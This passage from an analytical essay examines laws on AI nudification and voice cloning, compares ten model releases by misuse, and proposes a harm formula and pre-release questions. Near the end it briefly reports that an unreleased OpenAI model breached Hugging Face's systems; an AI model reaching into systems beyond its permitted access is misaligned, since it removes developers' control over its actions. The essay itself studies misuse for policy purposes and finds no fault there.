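Faisal describes the banned systems as "designed" to create such images, which suggests that the ban covers only specialised apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes a broader ban, under which providers may not place AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material. On Kitson's account, the ban covers a general image model that lacks these safeguards, even if most customers use it for harmless purposes.

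Kitson gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Deciding which safeguards are adequate will be the hard part. A regulator could not rely on companies' own scores, because they are not comparable, and would have to test every product with the same requests.

These rules are harder to apply to open weights. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that Article 5 prohibits, so releasing a nudification app for free does not exempt it. According to the Act's recitals, however, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the weights could therefore argue that it has not placed a system on the market, though anyone who offers the model through a website clearly has.

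If regulators accept that argument, the ban will apply to the Spaces on Hugging Face and to commercial nudification sites, but perhaps not to the company whose model they run. Kitson's two safeguards also suit hosted services best, because a developer cannot enforce either on a downloaded model.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small firms. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, less than Minnesota could demand for a single picture. That is a serious weakness if small operators cause much of the harm, although an order to stop operating may worry them more than the fine.

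NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It is too early to judge the law after one day, but the figure will be useful as a baseline if somebody repeats the count in a few months and also measures how many people visit the sites.

### Safeguards as a legal test

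Minnesota holds a company responsible for what its product generates, while the EU, according to Kitson, holds it responsible for the precautions it took. Arkansas is closer to the EU, because liability under its Act 827 depends on "reasonable safeguards". This kind of standard addresses xAI's objection that a careful company can be punished for one picture that slips through. It also gives companies a reason to test their products and keep the results, since they would need them in court.

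A reasonableness standard creates uncertainty because judges and regulators have to decide what is reasonable, usually after somebody has been hurt. A company with good lawyers may persuade them that a weak filter was normal for the industry. Minnesota's rule is harsher but easier to apply, because a victim only has to show the picture and where it came from.

Britain has concentrated on users, making it an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one to be made. In 2025 the government also proposed offences covering tools, first AI made to generate CSAM and later nudification tools. Rules about tools made for abuse are the easiest to defend, since hardly anybody has an honest use for such tools. A general image editor can do the same harm even though it wasn't made for that purpose, as Grok did.

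| Law | Who is responsible | Does the pictured person's consent matter? | Do safeguards protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | People who publish the image; sites that fail to remove it | Yes | No, the duty is to remove |
| HF 1606 (Minnesota, on hold) | Whoever owns or controls the tool | No | Only if they prevent the picture |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Companies that supply or use the system | Yes, if explicit | Yes, if adequate |
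| Creation offence (Britain) | The person who makes or requests the image | Yes | Not applicable |

The laws on tools will affect hosted services more than weights people have already downloaded. But if operators must have safeguards before they offer a model to the public, they have a reason to prefer one that is hard to misuse. That gives developers of new open-weight models a commercial reason to build in protection before release.

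## Comparing the cases and weighing a release

A law can penalise a developer for a harmful release, but the developer has to estimate the harm beforehand, usually with little evidence about its own product. The ten AI releases below are the closest thing it has to a record. The misuse figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the releases.

| Release | Who could use it | Could users remove the safeguards? | Did it accept a real person's photo or voice? | Was sharing built in? | How fast could the developer correct it? | Misuse measured |
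|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four partner institutions for the larger versions, then anyone | It had none built in | No, text only | No | Never, once people had downloaded a version | OpenAI found none in nine months |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | 200 trusted users, then a waiting list, then anyone | No | No realistic faces by July | No public feed | At once | At most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 saved or shared images, among early users |
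| Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2022 | Anyone with a good home computer | Yes | Yes, once others had added tools | No, but other sites spread its variants | Never, for existing copies | 37,075 sexual variants on Civitai |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Anyone, at first without identification or payment | No | Any recording | No | Within days | Fake celebrity clips within days, which nobody counted |
| Voice Engine, 2023 | A few partners, later approved customers | No | Yes, with the speaker's consent | No | At once | OpenAI has published no figures |
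| Wan 2.x, 2025 | Anyone with suitable hardware | Yes | Yes, a single photo | No, but other sites spread its variants | Never, for existing copies | 40.1% of results in sexual Reddit forums, 15.8% in general ones |
| ChatGPT images, 2025 | ChatGPT users | No | Photos of adults | No | At once | Tests only: 2.9% forbidden pictures on testers' prompts |
| VibeVoice, 2025 | Anyone | Yes | Any recording | No | 11 days to withdraw the code, never for existing copies | Microsoft reported misuse without figures |
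| Sora, 2025 | People with an invitation | No | Only the user's own recording, until March 2026 | Yes, a feed in the app | At once, but OpenAI took two weeks to block videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | OpenAI has published no figures |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | Any X user, later only subscribers | No | Any photo posted on X | Yes, public replies | At once, but X took two weeks from the start of the surge | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

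### Which differences track the outcomes

Private people were most exposed when a product accepted photographs of strangers. Stable Diffusion's early abusers mostly targeted celebrities, and the best-known victims of Sora's first weeks were famous or dead. On X, where users could give Grok any posted picture, private people made up more than a fifth of the targets by a rough automatic count. This pattern is more convincing than most in the table because it has a simple explanation, which is that a model cannot draw a face it has never seen.

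Hosting a model affects how long misuse lasts more than how much occurs. Grok was hosted and has the highest count in the table, but X could end most of the abuse by changing one rule, whereas people still use Stable Diffusion 1.x.

A hosted product's good record also doesn't apply to functions the company adds later. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues measured how often Reddit users discussed making videos with xAI's generator, Grok Imagine. It accounted for 12.7% of the results in the sexual forums, but its share there was only 0.58 times its share in the general forums. The ratio was 1.39 for Wan 2.x and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, both open models. By that measure, Grok would have seemed less worrying than either of them. A few weeks later xAI put image editing on X, and on 8 January one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images from Grok in one hour.

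Built-in sharing seems to multiply whatever the filters let through. Sora had a feed too, but OpenAI blocked most sexual material and did not accept photographs of other people. The Sora abuses that made the news were mainly degrading or unauthorised videos of famous people. The table includes only two social products, and Musk advertised one of them to his followers, so sharing by itself could account for much or little of the difference.

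### Comparisons that mislead

DALL-E 2's early users produced at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 saved or shared images, while Grok produced about 41,000 sexualised images of women per 100,000 images. OpenAI and the New York Times used different methods and looked at different kinds of user, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,000-fold. The products also differed in their rules on faces, their filters, their publicity and their owners' attitudes, and this comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

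ChatGPT's image generator is a closer match for Grok. Both run on their developers' servers, serve the general public and accept photographs of adults. ChatGPT has much stricter sexual filters and does not post its pictures under the victim's photograph. However, outsiders could count Grok's pictures because they were public on X, but they cannot count ChatGPT's, so the last column partly reflects how visible the misuse was.

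Comparing Voice Engine with ElevenLabs gives little evidence about fraud, because the official statistics do not record which company's software a criminal used. The fall in sexual variants between Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x is also confounded, because overall use of the model collapsed.

Changes within one product are better evidence than differences between companies, because far fewer other things vary. X had the same owner, the same model and largely the same users on 30 December as on 2 January, yet Grok's output rose about fourteenfold after Musk's posts. It fell after the restrictions, though public anger may have caused some of the fall.

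### A formula for added harm

A developer can set out its reasoning about misuse in one line:

H = N × m × s × h × (1 − d)

- *H* is the harm that the release adds.
- *N* is the number of requests.
- *m* is the share of requests that are abusive.
- *s* is the share of abusive requests that get past the safeguards.
- *h* is the harm that each abusive picture or recording does.
- *d* is the share that people would have made anyway with other tools.

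Suppose a photo-editing tool receives a million requests a month, one in 1,000 is abusive, and 5% of those get past the filters. The tool makes 50 abusive pictures a month. If people would have made half of them elsewhere, the release adds 25 a month. The company can use the same calculation to compare its options. Halving the share of abusive requests that get past the filters prevents as much harm as halving the number of users, and inconveniences far fewer people.

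The product of the first three terms, *N* × *m* × *s*, is the number of abusive pictures delivered. For Grok, Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If people would have made 90% of them anyway, Grok added 180,000. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video probably does more harm than a picture of someone in a bikini, but MrDeepFakes had taken years to reach that total.

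The 1.8 million includes an unknown number of pictures the woman had agreed to, and the 90% is an assumption. The table shows how much the answer depends on both.

| Share that people would have made anyway | If none of the women had agreed | If half had agreed | If 90% had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| 50% | 900,000 | 450,000 | 90,000 |
| 90% | 180,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 |
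| 99% | 18,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 |

The 90% is probably too high, which favors xAI. Even if each of the five other leading deepfake sites made 79 images an hour, the average Genevieve Oh reported, they would have produced about 85,000 in nine days. To make 1.62 million more, they would have had to work at 20 times their usual rate. Private nudification apps might have met some of the demand, and nobody counts their output. But many of Grok's users were joining a public joke, and it seems unlikely that nine in ten would otherwise have looked for such an app.

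Response time matters as much as any term in the formula. Grok made an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Assuming an even rate, X would have prevented about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million images if it had switched off image editing at the end of 2 January, by which time French prosecutors and the Indian government had reacted.

### What a small trial would have found

If xAI had let Grok answer only 1% of these requests and nobody had checked the results until the end, Grok would have made about 18,000 sexualised images of women over the nine days instead of 1.8 million, assuming users behaved the same way. With 41% of the pictures sexualised, an employee who checked 100 random pictures on the first afternoon would almost certainly have found more than 25 sexualised ones.

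Rarer abuse takes a larger sample to find. CCDH classed 101 of its 20,000 sampled pictures as sexualised images of children, or about one in 200. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* random pictures is 1 − (1 − 0.00505)^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 590 pictures. A few people could check that many in a day, but any such images they found could be illegal, so the company would need a lawful procedure for handling them.

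A trial would not have reproduced the surge exactly. People copied what they saw other users doing, so a function available to one person in 100 might have attracted fewer abusive requests, and the low total might have reassured staff. The share of requests that were abusive would have been a better measure. AI Forensics collected its pictures mostly before the surge, and 53% of them already showed somebody in minimal attire.

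Even a short trial hurts people who never agreed to take part. A company can reduce this harm by starting with adult volunteers who edit their own photographs and try to get past the filters. It can then open the function to a small random group of accounts, with a stopping rule already in place.

### Terms that nobody can measure

A company that hosts its model knows *N*, and it can estimate *s* before release by sending the product hostile requests. It can estimate *m* from a sample of real requests, but only roughly, because a request seldom shows whether the person in the photograph agreed. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't measure any of these afterward, and *s* is close to 1 for anyone able to remove the safeguards. The formula is therefore least useful for decisions about releasing weights, which can't be undone.

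Nobody can measure *d*, because it concerns what people would have done without the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systematic data on how often AI-enabled crime occurs and how severe it is are limited, which makes it hard to assess how much AI adds. Most of the evidence on fake content comes from databases of incidents that somebody happened to report.

The harm of each picture, *h*, varies too much for an average to mean much. One woman may shrug off a bikini picture, while another may lose her job over a fake nude. Harm also does not grow in proportion to the number of pictures. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that one plaintiff, still a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph of her. The court has not ruled on this. If the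 allegation is true, those images represent one terribly harmed victim, and a company that counted only pictures would mistake her for thousands of people.

The terms also affect each other. Grok's users saw that requests succeeded and sent more of them, so weak safeguards raised *N* and *m* as well as *s*. Multiplying the previous month's figures would have given an estimate for January that was far too low.

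The term (1 − *d*) contains a less obvious assumption, that a picture made with another tool would have done the same harm. Many pictures from a nudification app stay on one man's phone, whereas Grok posted its pictures under the woman's photograph. Let *h*′ be the harm of the picture the user would otherwise have made. The added harm is *N* × *m* × *s* × (*h* − *d* × *h*′). If a private picture does half the harm of a public one and *d* is still 0.9, Grok added as much harm as 990,000 public pictures, more than five times the earlier answer.

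Small increases in harm also add up, as the International AI Safety Report warns about successive open releases. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing harm, each developer can call its own contribution modest, but total harm ends up 2.6 times as large.

### Consent against cost-benefit reasoning

Some people would reject the formula itself because they believe that other people's convenience cannot outweigh a woman's control over sexual images of her own body, however many users are satisfied.

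Suppose ten million people each get one unit of enjoyment from a photo editor that lets through 100 fake nudes, and each fake nude does 10,000 units of harm to the woman in it. The enjoyment totals ten million units and the harm one million, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test. With enough users, a release would pass with any number of fake nudes. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued against this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks, whom staff can free only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should free him without waiting for the match to end, however many people were watching.

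A defender of cost-benefit reasoning can answer that the company should weigh the harm against what the editor's ability to undress people adds, not against the value of the whole editor. That ability adds very little for honest users, so those ten million people would enjoy the editor almost as much without it. For a hosted product, a calculation done this way and the consent rule usually lead to the same decision, because the developer can remove one function and keep the others.

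The formula and the consent view differ over *d*. A developer that relies on the formula may decide that a fake nude matters less if another website would have made it. But the woman in the picture has been wronged either way, and if the company's own software made the picture, the company took part. A doctor who operates without consent isn't excused because a colleague would have done the same. The consent view is more convincing here, at least for companies that generate the pictures themselves.

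The consent view is hard to apply to risk, however. No filter is perfect, and a rule that forbade any chance of contributing to a non-consensual picture would also forbid cameras and Photoshop. Supporters of the view have to decide how much precaution is enough, and to do that they need estimates of *s* and *N* like everyone else. Some pictures also don't need their subject's consent. Few people think a cartoonist should ask the president's permission, for example.

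A workable position is to require consent for the functions that depend on it, mainly sexual images of identifiable people and copies of their voices. A company would not offer these without a serious check of consent, however much other users would benefit. It could then use the formula for the remaining choices, such as how strict to make a filter or how many users to admit. This position is hardest to apply to open weights, because the developer cannot reliably remove the function or check anyone's consent. It has to rely on estimates of harm instead, even though the data are worst for open weights.

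### Expression, art, disability and competition

The formula includes harm but omits the honest uses that safeguards block. Joanne Jang objected to broad refusals because they block such uses. Developers can measure part of this loss by testing how often a product refuses harmless requests.

The case for free expression is strongest for satire and consensual sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and abusive nudes, and that some countries would probably protect the consensual ones as speech. They think sexual AI tools for adults could be ethical if developers collected training data with consent and worked hard to prevent abuse. This is a good argument for building a check that adult performers can pass, but not for giving strangers the same function without a check, because a performer's freedom to alter her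 own pictures doesn't extend to anyone else's.

Artistic uses are less of a problem for developers than the public debate suggests, because most illustrators can work with invented people. Restrictions do take something away from artists who work with recognisable people. They also take something away from artists who want to alter or study a model, because that requires its weights.

The strongest objection to leaving a function out altogether is that some disabled people need it. A patient who has lost her speech wants a copy of her voice, so making one is acceptable under the consent view, and the only obstacle is proving that she agrees. A developer can serve such patients through clinics that vouch for them, without opening the function to the public.

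Developers also say that if they are strict, their users will move to a less careful rival. Some abusers do choose a product for its looser limits. The complaint against xAI alleges that the stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive. If abusers look for the most permissive product, a strict company can expect its refusals to send some of them elsewhere, which limits what its restraint achieves. The most permissive company cannot use that excuse, because the other products would have refused and *d* is lower for its pictures than for any other company's.

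Losing honest customers is one reason the strict company may want a law that binds its competitors. Kamachee and colleagues add that the rules should take a developer's size into account, since small developers and academics find it harder to afford measures such as a staged release.

### What published guidance recommends

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to the method above. It gives voluntary advice from the US AI Safety Institute. The misuses it covers include CSAM and NCII, which it treats as current harms, and AI-assisted biological weapons, which it describes as a possible future harm.

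NIST advises developers to start assessing misuse risks before they train a model. They should study similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models, and list who might misuse the new one, how, and with what result. For each threat, they should estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the abuser could do using existing tools. They should then test the model, have an outside team attack the safeguards, and add protection or delay the release if the remaining risk is too high. NIST also suggests offering a model on the developer's own servers before publishing its weights.

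Its most useful addition is a margin of safety, a gap that the developer leaves between its estimate of the risk and the risk it will accept. The margin should be larger when the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain. A company unsure whether *d* in the formula is 0.5 or 0.9 would plan for 0.5. For Grok, that would raise the estimate from 180,000 added pictures to 900,000.

The draft gives much less help with applying this to intimate images. Its two detailed appendices are on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. NIST says that imitating abusers realistically, such as by generating NCII, may be unethical, but it does not work out a substitute. Developers could recruit consenting adults for most of these tests.

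The definition of a foundation model causes a bigger problem, because it requires at least tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion ran in about seven gigabytes of graphics memory, far too little for a model of that size, and the "14B" in the name of one Wan 2.1 video model stands for 14 billion parameters. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse smaller models but excludes them from the scope. Read literally, the draft omits most of the open models known for making fake nudes, even though it lists such images as a concern.

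The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Chinese-led international body, sorts risks by how they unfold. For harms that happen often and spread fast, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for dangerous-capability tests before release, preset limits, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down. Fake intimate images fit both descriptions, since they spread within minutes and a victim can never be sure that every copy is gone. The Grok case showed that prompt response works poorly on its own. The conference also examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so a developer often has no central record of what went wrong elsewhere.

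Child-safety organisations ask developers to do more and to start earlier. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends protecting children at every step from development to maintenance, rather than building first and dealing with safety later. Thorn sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But in its survey, one in eight teenagers personally knew someone whom abusers had targeted, which is a reason for urgency.

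### What the labs' own safety frameworks cover

Large AI companies have also written frontier safety frameworks, in which they describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them, including delaying or stopping a release. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own.

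The 2026 edition lists the risks that 12 of these frameworks cover. Only Cohere's entry mentions child sexual exploitation, and none mentions fraud or intimate images of adults. xAI's entry lists loss of control and malicious use, including weapons, with extra safeguards for cases such as large-scale violence or terrorism. Nothing in that summary would have stopped xAI from putting its image editor on X. The 12 do not include frameworks from Stability AI, Alibaba or ElevenLabs.

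OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. This choice follows from OpenAI's criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Fake nudes are plausible, immediate and often irreversible for the person shown, but they are hard to measure and aren't novel, because people already made them with Photoshop. Telephone fraud is even older. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

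Other companies explain their choices less clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 18% for how well it classified known risks, partly because Meta did not justify limiting itself to cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

Companies deal with NCII and fraud mainly through usage policies, product filters and separate programmes to protect children. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM and practical resources for other developers, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. These measures may do more for victims than a paragraph in a framework would. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the frameworks narrow, since a document about catastrophes could lose its force if it also covered every ordinary crime.

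This division leaves victims of image abuse without a rule that would require the company to stop. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the critical level until it has adequate safeguards. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company suspends those who do it, but the policy sets no rate of abuse at which the company itself must withdraw a function. The frameworks also have weaknesses, including few numerical thresholds and little outside checking, but if a company published a comparable limit for sexual edits of real people, it would be easier to hold the company to it.

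OpenAI may yet change its approach. In May 2026 it published a further document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as their foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was responding to one unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face's systems and another's ability in cybersecurity, so the revision seems unlikely to focus on intimate images.

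### Questions to answer before release

1. **Can the product do without the hazardous function?** After withdrawing VibeVoice's code, Microsoft gave its next speech model a fixed set of voices. Three of the five partners OpenAI described for Voice Engine mainly needed more voices or languages.
2. **If not, how will the person in the photograph or recording agree?** A tick box did not stop Consumer Reports from cloning a colleague's voice, and impostors passed Sora's recorded check within a day. Outsiders should attack the check before customers do.
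3. **What can the model do once somebody has removed the safeguards?** Stability AI let users adjust its filter. None of the ten developers of open video models reported retraining a copy as an abuser would, which is the test that matters before publishing weights.
4. **What does the release add for someone who already has other tools?** Grok's pictures were nothing new, but no nudification app had put them in front of the victim's own followers.
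5. **What will staff count during the first stage, and which figure will make them stop?** OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages without setting one.
6. **Who can switch the function off, and how soon?** Grok's surge began on New Year's Eve, after a year in which xAI's safety team had reportedly consisted of two or three people.
7. **How will someone who isn't a customer discover and report a picture of herself?** Sora showed people the drafts that others had made with their likeness, but only if they had registered. Mallory Jones did not learn of the fake pictures of her for more than seven months.
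8. **Whom will the safeguards shut out, and is there another way in?** The young patient in Rhode Island could not have read OpenAI's consent sentence aloud, but her doctors could have vouched for her.
9. **Which results will the company publish?** OpenAI reported in 2025 how often it refused harmless requests, and left that figure out in 2026.
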